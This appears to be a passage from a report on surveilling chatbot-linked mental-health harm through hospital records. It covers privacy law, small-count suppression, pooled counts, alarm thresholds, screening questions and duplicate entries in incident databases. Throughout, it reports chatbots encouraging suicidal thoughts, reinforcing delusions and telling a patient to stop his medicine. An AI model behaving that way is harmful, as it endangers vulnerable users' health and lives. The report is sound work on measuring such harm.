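The US has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, governs most hospitals and doctors, including those at Vanderbilt. It allows access to records without each patient's permission in four main ways.

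| Route | Main condition | Use in a search for harm from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiver for research** | A review board finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver and the data | Researchers can read full notes |
| **Public health disclosure** | The law authorises an agency to collect the information to prevent or control disease or injury | A health department could collect cases from many hospitals |
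| **Limited data set** | The hospital removes names and other direct identifiers, and the recipient signs an agreement | Hospitals can share notes with the dates left in |
| **De-identification** | The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small | Almost anyone can use the data |

The 18 identifiers include every part of a date except the year. With these identifiers removed from the notes, researchers could not tell whether a case from 2024 came before or after GPT-4o's release that May. To study timing, they would need to use one of the other routes or get an expert's approval to keep the dates.

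HIPAA's public health provision seems to fit surveillance best, but it requires an agency with legal authority to collect this kind of information. HIPAA also lets hospitals report problems with a medicine to its manufacturer, because the FDA regulates medicines. That provision would not cover reports about a general-purpose chatbot that the FDA doesn't regulate.

HIPAA gives stronger protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a therapist's notes on what was said in a counselling session, kept separately from the rest of the patient's record. Neither the research waiver nor the public health route applies to them, so a researcher needs the patient's written permission. These notes would be the most likely place for a therapist to describe how a delusion had developed over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Summaries of symptoms, diagnosis and progress don't count as psychotherapy notes,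 so a search could still find "ChatGPT told him he was right" in the main record. A medical examiner investigating a death can obtain the separate notes without the patient's permission.

School records, usually including a school nurse's notes, come under a different law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). A school that receives federal funding generally needs consent from a parent or adult student before sharing identifiable records. The research exception covers studies done for schools to develop tests, run student aid or improve teaching. A study of whether chatbots harm pupils' mental health doesn't clearly fit any of these purposes. A school could still search its own files and publish totals, or release records after removing everything that could identify a pupil.

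### Published court rulings

Anyone can read a published court ruling without these permissions, so a critic who doubts one of the 2,184 entries in Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations can check it against the ruling. Nobody outside the Danish region can check the records of the 38 patients in this way.

Courts are less open about some of the people whom chatbots may have harmed. Family courts in England, for example, usually sit in private. Some people told the Human Line Project that a parent had lost custody of a child after becoming absorbed in a chatbot. The only official account of such a case might be in a file that the public can't see. Published rulings are therefore most useful for studying harms that people cause or suffer in their public roles, such as a lawyer's false citations.

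### What researchers cannot publish

The Danish team was not allowed to describe the 38 patients' exact symptoms, because readers might have recognised a patient. It could not share the notes either. Readers can learn that 11 patients had delusions, but not what any of them believed or what the chatbot was thought to have done.

The team also withheld every count below five. This rule, called small-number suppression, protects people in small groups. If a report showed that one teenager in a small town had an eating disorder linked to ChatGPT, her classmates might guess who she was.

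Suppressing small counts doesn't always hide as much as intended. The Danish paper lists seven problems with fewer than five patients each, in order of frequency, with mania first. If each of the 38 patients was counted once, under their main problem, these seven problems account for 16 patients in total. Mania must then account for three or four, since seven groups of two or fewer could hold only 14. To prevent this kind of deduction, statisticians sometimes withhold a larger number as well, which leaves readers with even less information.

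The Vanderbilt team was able to report much smaller groups, including one of a single patient. HIPAA sets no minimum group size, but some American data holders do. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, doesn't let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10.

#### A severe harm at ten hospitals

Suppression does the most damage when a harm is rare everywhere. Suppose ten hospitals each search their notes for suicide attempts that a chatbot encouraged. Each hospital finds one in the first year and three in the second.

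| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases at each hospital** | 1 | 3 |
| **What each hospital publishes** | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 5 |
| **True total** | 10 | 30 |
| **Total a reader can work out** | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |

The harm has tripled without changing any published figure. Unless the hospitals report zero separately, a reader can't tell whether there were any cases. Common problems such as anxiety would pass the threshold and appear in all ten reports, so anyone who relied on the reports would think that chatbots mainly caused milder harm.

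### Pooling totals without sharing notes

The ten hospitals could solve this by each running the same search and giving their counts to a coordinator, who would publish only the total of 30. The notes would stay at each hospital. The FDA's Sentinel system studies the safety of medicines in a similar way. It sends one program to many organisations that hold health data and collects summaries from them.

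Some hospitals might not be allowed to reveal a count of three, even to a coordinator. Ten hospitals with 3 cases each can still find their total by passing along a running total that starts from a secret number. The first hospital picks the secret number, say 5,812, adds its 3 cases and sends 5,815 to the second. The second adds its 3 and sends 5,818 to the third, and each hospital after that does the same. The tenth sends 5,842 back to the first, which subtracts the secret number and announces the total of 30. A hospital's count stays hidden from the others unless the hospitals before and after it compare the numbers they sent and received.

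Publishing more than one total can still reveal a small count. If the first total was 30 and a later report left out one hospital and gave a total of 27, a reader could subtract and find that the missing hospital had 3 cases. The group would need to decide in advance which totals to publish.

If the hospitals split the total of 30 cases among four chatbots and three age groups, the 12 groups would average 2.5 people each, and most would again be too small to publish. Regulators would learn that a severe harm was becoming more common, but perhaps not which company's product was involved.

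Pooling counts from several hospitals also can't correct differences in judgement. If readers at one hospital count every patient who mentions a chatbot during a crisis and readers at another require proof that it gave harmful advice, the total mixes two definitions. The hospitals can't exchange real notes, but they could all label the same 200 invented ones. Readers who disagreed about these would probably disagree about real notes too, and the group could revise its definition before counting begins. The Danish and Vanderbilt teams could compare their standards this way without either breaking its privacy rules.

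Any patient treated at two of the hospitals would also be counted twice. To find these duplicates, the hospitals would have to compare coded identities, which requires further permission. Even without that comparison, a search of ten hospitals may need ten approvals. The Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet bill proposed a single contact point for Danish requests that involve several record holders.

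The European Health Data Space offers a different solution. Its regulation, published on EUR-Lex, allows the European Commission to provide a secure system for the combined data of two or more countries if they request it. One team could then read every note and apply one definition. This would remove much of the inconsistency, but the team would still need readers for each language, and more people's psychiatric notes would be in one place.

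Neither method gives the public any detail about individual patients. Aarhus University reports that Østergaard called for case reports. These could provide that detail, since patients would consent to being described, but patients who still believe what a chatbot told them are less likely to agree.

### Patients' objections

Patients tell clinicians about chatbots in order to get treatment. A patient might reasonably object to a researcher reading those words for another purpose, even if the researcher never learned her name and the study helped other people.

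The strength of this objection depends partly on how many notes people read. In Denmark, the two researchers read only 181 notes, on 126 patients. The search left them no notes to read on the other 99.8% of patients.

Checking thoroughly for what the search missed would mean reading about 710,000 more records, nearly all about people who had never mentioned a chatbot. The Danish order forbids researchers to process more information than they need, so a region's lawyers might well refuse to allow this. A team might then have to accept a rough estimate of recall from a much smaller sample, which would protect more people's privacy but give weaker evidence about the search's accuracy.

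#### Whether free text can be anonymous

Software can remove names, addresses and dates from a note, but the events it describes may still identify the patient. Anyone who had followed the news would recognise the Windsor Castle intruder from a note about him. Cases of chatbot harm are often worth studying because they involve unusual delusions or extreme events, so these notes may be harder to anonymise than most.

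When records cover only a few people, those people may still be identifiable after their names are removed. Partly for this reason, the EU health data regulation (EUR-Lex) treats some anonymous data as highly sensitive when it is sent outside the EU. The London and European systems therefore control who can use the data and what they can take out, as well as removing names.

#### What patients and the public think

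*Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford et al., 2020) describes a citizens' jury in the UK. Eighteen members of the public spent three days hearing from experts, questioning them and discussing whether researchers should be able to use the written parts of medical records. The jurors supported sharing medical data for research but were more cautious about free text than about structured data such as test results. They preferred to have a computer extract information from large numbers of notes. Their main concerns were privacy and not knowing how the data would be used, and they wanted patients to be kept informed and given a clear way to opt out.

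The Danish search partly fits these preferences, since software did most of the searching and people read few notes. It fits less well with the jurors' wish to keep patients informed, because the region waived the requirement for consent. But 18 jurors can't represent the public, and they considered medical records in general, so people might feel differently about psychiatric notes or about a search meant to check on technology companies.

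#### Whether patients would say less

Patients who learn that researchers search their notes may stop mentioning chatbots. In a US survey that Agaku and colleagues published in 2014, about one in eight adults said they had withheld information from a health professional because they worried about its security. The survey was about the security of health information in general, so it doesn't show how many patients would withhold information because of a search for chatbot harm.

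If one in eight of the patients who would have mentioned a chatbot kept quiet, the count in the report's first example would fall from 60 cases to about 53. If this happened just after a company released a new model, researchers might wrongly conclude that the new model was safer.

Patients who know their records may be searched might stop telling staff about their chatbot use, which could harm them more than it harms the research. A nurse who doesn't know that ChatGPT is telling a man to stop taking his medicine can't discuss it with him. Keeping the searches secret might prevent this for a while, but patients who found out later would have more reason to distrust the hospital. A hospital could instead explain the searches, let patients opt out, and check whether mentions of harmless chatbot use fell along with mentions of harmful use after the announcement. A fall in both would suggest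 that patients were saying less or staff were writing less down.

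## Turning single studies into continuous monitoring

A hospital with permission to search its notes could run the same search every six months instead of once. Staff would have little extra to read, since the Danish search returned only 181 notes from 34 months, or about 32 per half-year. But the counts are useful only if they are comparable, which requires a fixed definition of a case, a search that staff repeat on schedule, a denominator (the number of people who could have become cases) and a rule for when a count is high enough to investigate.

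Repeated counts can show a trend even if each one misses most of the harm. If notes capture one case in ten every year, a doubling of harm still doubles the count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, relies on the same argument that stable biases cancel out when researchers compare two periods. But biases can shift when product names change or when readers slowly become stricter or more lenient. To detect a change in the readers, a team could mix the same 50 old notes into every batch and check whether the readers still judge them the same way.

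### Stating the question

Mengesha and colleagues give every monitoring question four parts. For chatbots and psychosis, they might look like this:

| Part | What it fixes | Example for a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | The population | Among patients with a psychotic disorder |
| **Opportunity** | The AI system and people's contact with it | who used a chatbot, |
| **Risk event** | The outcome | how many have notes describing a chatbot making their symptoms worse |
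| **Timeframe** | The period | in each half-year? |

If the hospital started by tracking worsening psychosis and switched halfway through to tracking any harm to mental health, its count would jump because it would now include eating disorders.

The second part, the number of patients who use chatbots, is the hardest to fill in. Neither the Danish nor the Vanderbilt team knew this number for its own patients, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that there are few estimates for patients in treatment. The number is also changing fast. In a British Psychological Society survey, 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists reported a 49% rise in a year in patients using AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). If that is right, recorded cases could grow by half in a year without any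 chatbot becoming more dangerous.

Mengesha's team tried its method on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The risk event was the chatbot encouraging these thoughts or failing to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations about suicide or self-harm** | 4 million | 12 million |
| **Those with a harmful response** | 2.4 million | 4 million |
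| **Share with a harmful response** | 60% | 33% |

The team labeled this pattern "mitigating" because exposure grew while the harm per conversation fell. If the harm per conversation had grown too, the label would have been "escalating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the team gave "mitigating" a weight of about 59%, "escalating" about 10%, and "unclassifiable" the rest.

The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's assessments of its own models, which the team also applied to other companies' chatbots. If OpenAI graded its models too generously, the label could be wrong. Hospital records could provide an outside check. On these estimates, harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025. Recorded cases should have risen by a similar factor if clinicians' habits stayed the same and a harmful conversation was equally likely to lead to illness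 in both years.

### When to raise an alarm

Vanderbilt's 28 cases of AI psychosis in about 40 months work out at 4.2 per half-year. Some half-years will have more by chance. If cases occur independently and the average, m, never changes, the probability of exactly k cases in a half-year is

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718. Adding up the probabilities for nine cases or more gives 2.8%. A hospital that raised an alarm at nine would therefore have a false alarm about once in 18 years.

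The same rule would often miss a real change. If the rate doubled to 8.4, the count would reach nine in only 46% of half-years. Lowering the threshold to eight would raise this to 60% but more than double the rate of false alarms.

Pooling the counts of ten similar hospitals would help far more, and they can do this without sharing notes. Their combined count would average 42, and an alarm set at 55 would have about the same false alarm rate as an alarm set at nine in one hospital.

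| | One hospital, alarm at 9 | Ten hospitals, alarm at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm when nothing has changed** | 3% | 3% |
| **Catches a 25% rise** | 9% | 38% |
| **Catches a 50% rise** | 19% | 86% |
| **Catches a doubling** | 46% | More than 99% |

The pooled alarm works only for changes that affect most of the hospitals. If cases doubled at one hospital, the pooled average would rise only from 42 to about 46, and the alarm would sound about 11% of the time. Each hospital could also keep its own alarm, but at least one of the ten would sound falsely in about a quarter of half-year periods.

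These figures assume a constant rate, but Psychiatric News reported that 24 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases came after May 2024, or about 6.2 cases per half-year compared with 1.4 before. At the later rate, an alarm set at nine cases would give a false alarm in about one half-year in six. Raising the threshold to 12 would bring false alarms back below 3% and catch a doubling of the rate 58% of the time.

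If a hospital kept recalculating its average from the latest counts, a slow rise in harm would raise the average too and never set off the alarm. The hospital would do better to calculate how many cases to expect from the number of patients who use chatbots, but that number is the missing denominator.

### A lesson from a withdrawn vaccine

Drug-safety researchers face these difficulties too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) describes the side effects of psychiatric medicines as often subjective, slow to appear and hard to separate from the illness. The United States relies on several systems to find these effects, including a database of side-effect reports and the Sentinel network.

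The history of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how such systems can work together. By July 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. At least 11 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. But about 51 in every 100,000 infants went to hospital with this condition each year anyway, and infants had received about 1.5 million doses. Chance alone would have produced about

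1,500,000 × (51 ÷ 100,000) × (7 ÷ 365) ≈ 15

cases in the week after a dose.

A rule requiring more reports than expected by chance would not have raised an alarm. But officials knew that doctors report only some cases, and early results from studies that actively looked for cases suggested a higher risk. They recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and its maker withdrew it in October. Later research estimated the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

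When incomplete records show a suspicious number of cases involving chatbots, researchers should actively look for more. A hospital whose count reached nine, for example, could ask its next few hundred patients about chatbots instead of waiting another six months for more notes.

Officials in 1999 could calculate an expected number of cases because they knew roughly how many doses infants had received and how common the blockage was without the vaccine. Hospitals don't know the equivalent figures for chatbots. There is also no dedicated public reporting system like the one for vaccines, although *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a register where professionals, users and families could report harm.

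Existing laws don't fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents but doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law on advanced AI and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only extreme events such as catastrophes and security breaches, so they would not cover a patient whose delusion grew worse.

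### Asking patients about AI

The simplest way to learn how many patients use chatbots is to ask them. In a 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* paper, Shaddy Saba and William Weeks propose that clinicians ask about chatbot use just as they already ask about sleep, exercise and alcohol. Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, suggested some wording in an NPR story. The clinician would first mention that many people use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the patient has tried it, what helped and what caused problems. A psychologist in Delaware told NPR that she was considering adding such questions to her intake form.

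Other clinicians are working on longer interviews. ADAA describes a group of more than a dozen practitioners from six continents that has developed a framework for assessing patients who disclose chatbot use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* includes questions such as what it is like when the patient can't use AI, and whether AI has played a role in decisions about medication. Nobody has validated AWARE, and its developers did not design it for screening. They advise clinicians to adjust the depth of questioning to the patient.

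Letting staff decide whom to question is sensible for care, but it would make the counts unreliable because staff would mostly question the patients they already suspected. A hospital could ask every patient one short question in the same words, and keep the longer interview for those who say yes. It would have to test the question first, since Kahlon and colleagues found no validated one.

If a hospital started asking everyone, it would move from passive to active surveillance, and its count would jump. Suppose the notes now capture a quarter of cases and asking raises this to three quarters. Vanderbilt's average would triple to 12.6 cases per half-year, and the alarm set at nine would sound 88% of the time even though no more patients had been harmed.

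Hospitals can prepare for this jump by introducing the question at different times. If ten hospitals began asking in different months and each one's count rose when it began, the rise would probably come from asking, but a simultaneous rise at all ten would need another explanation. If a count tripled after a hospital began asking, that would suggest the old notes had captured only about a third of the cases that asking can find.

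Staff could also record whether the patient mentioned the chatbot before being asked about it. Counts of these unprompted mentions would roughly continue the old series, but they would fall if staff asked early in the appointment, before patients had a chance to raise the subject.

### Structured fields and codes

Answers in free text are still hard to count. AWARE's developers point out that "uses ChatGPT" is of little use to a clinician, and offer a fuller model note about a patient who talks to ChatGPT for one to two hours a day, copes better with anxiety and denies using AI for support with suicidal thoughts. A search for "ChatGPT" near "suicidal" would return this note, although it describes no harm. Searches can also miss relevant notes. The London patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had a care plan that said "no ChatGPT".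 Software that discards mentions after the word "no" would drop that entry, even though his doctors wrote it because they thought the chatbot might be reinforcing his delusions.

A structured field would avoid both errors. Staff would choose "yes", "no" or "not asked" from a menu, name the product and indicate whether it seemed to help or harm. The "not asked" option matters most, because if the field defaulted to "no", every patient staff forgot to ask would count as a non-user. Researchers would still need the written note to find out what the chatbot had done. No hospital appears to have published a pilot of such a field.

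A standard code for AI-related harm could work across many hospitals. American hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10-CM, the US version of an international list. CDC's *Tentative Agenda September 2026* (2026) lists 40 topics, plus minor amendments, for a meeting on changes to the codes. The topics include side effects of kratom (a plant-based drug), electric shock drowning and exposure to hexane, but none of their titles mentions AI. The public can still propose a code, though CDC's *ICD-10-CM Proposal Process* requires proposals to explain why it is needed and why it matters clinically.

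A code for a new illness would be hard to justify. In a September commentary, Psychiatric Times (2025) called it "far too early" to consider diagnoses such as chatbot-induced psychosis, because there were so few systematic studies. An external-cause code would be easier to justify. Hospitals use these codes alongside a diagnosis to record how an injury came about, such as a fall or a dog bite. A clinician could diagnose psychosis as usual and add a code for chatbot involvement, without treating AI psychosis as a separate illness.

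Somebody would still have to link the illness to the chatbot, so the code would miss every case in which nobody asked about chatbot use. The early figures would also be misleading, because the count would climb from zero for several years as staff learned that the code existed, and this would look like a growing epidemic.

### The same harm in several databases

Hospital counts would join public databases that already list harm from AI, such as the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles the monitor from news reports and has logged the Danish study as an incident. The AI-generated text of that entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", although the Danish researchers wrote only of potential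 harm.

That entry counts 38 patients as one incident, and other entries cover very different numbers of people. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) concerns the chat logs of 19 users. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) combines several patients and legal complaints from different news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) concerns a test of five chatbots with simulated patients. The test harmed nobody, but the entry still classes it as direct harm.

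One person can also appear in several sources. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Stanford research drew partly on chat logs from the Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied the 185 accounts to King's College London. A man who contacted the group after a hospital stay could be in the hospital's count, both studies and a newspaper article about him. The OECD monitor could then log the studies and the article as three incidents.

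Mengesha and colleagues measured how much this can inflate a count. They searched the OECD monitor for US incidents relevant to their question about self-harm, then removed duplicates and entries that combined several stories.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching entries** | 8 | 77 |
| **Individual cases left** | 1 | 3 |

The number of entries grew almost tenfold, while the number of separate cases rose from one to three. The AI Incident Database had a different problem. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 gave an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms, but nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

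To avoid such errors, a monitoring system should count people rather than articles and record where each case was first identified. It should list a study as evidence about cases, not as a new incident. Even then, privacy rules would usually prevent anyone from checking whether a patient in a hospital's count also appears in a news story, so hospital and news counts should be kept in separate series. Adding the 38 Danish patients to the OECD's total would count them twice.
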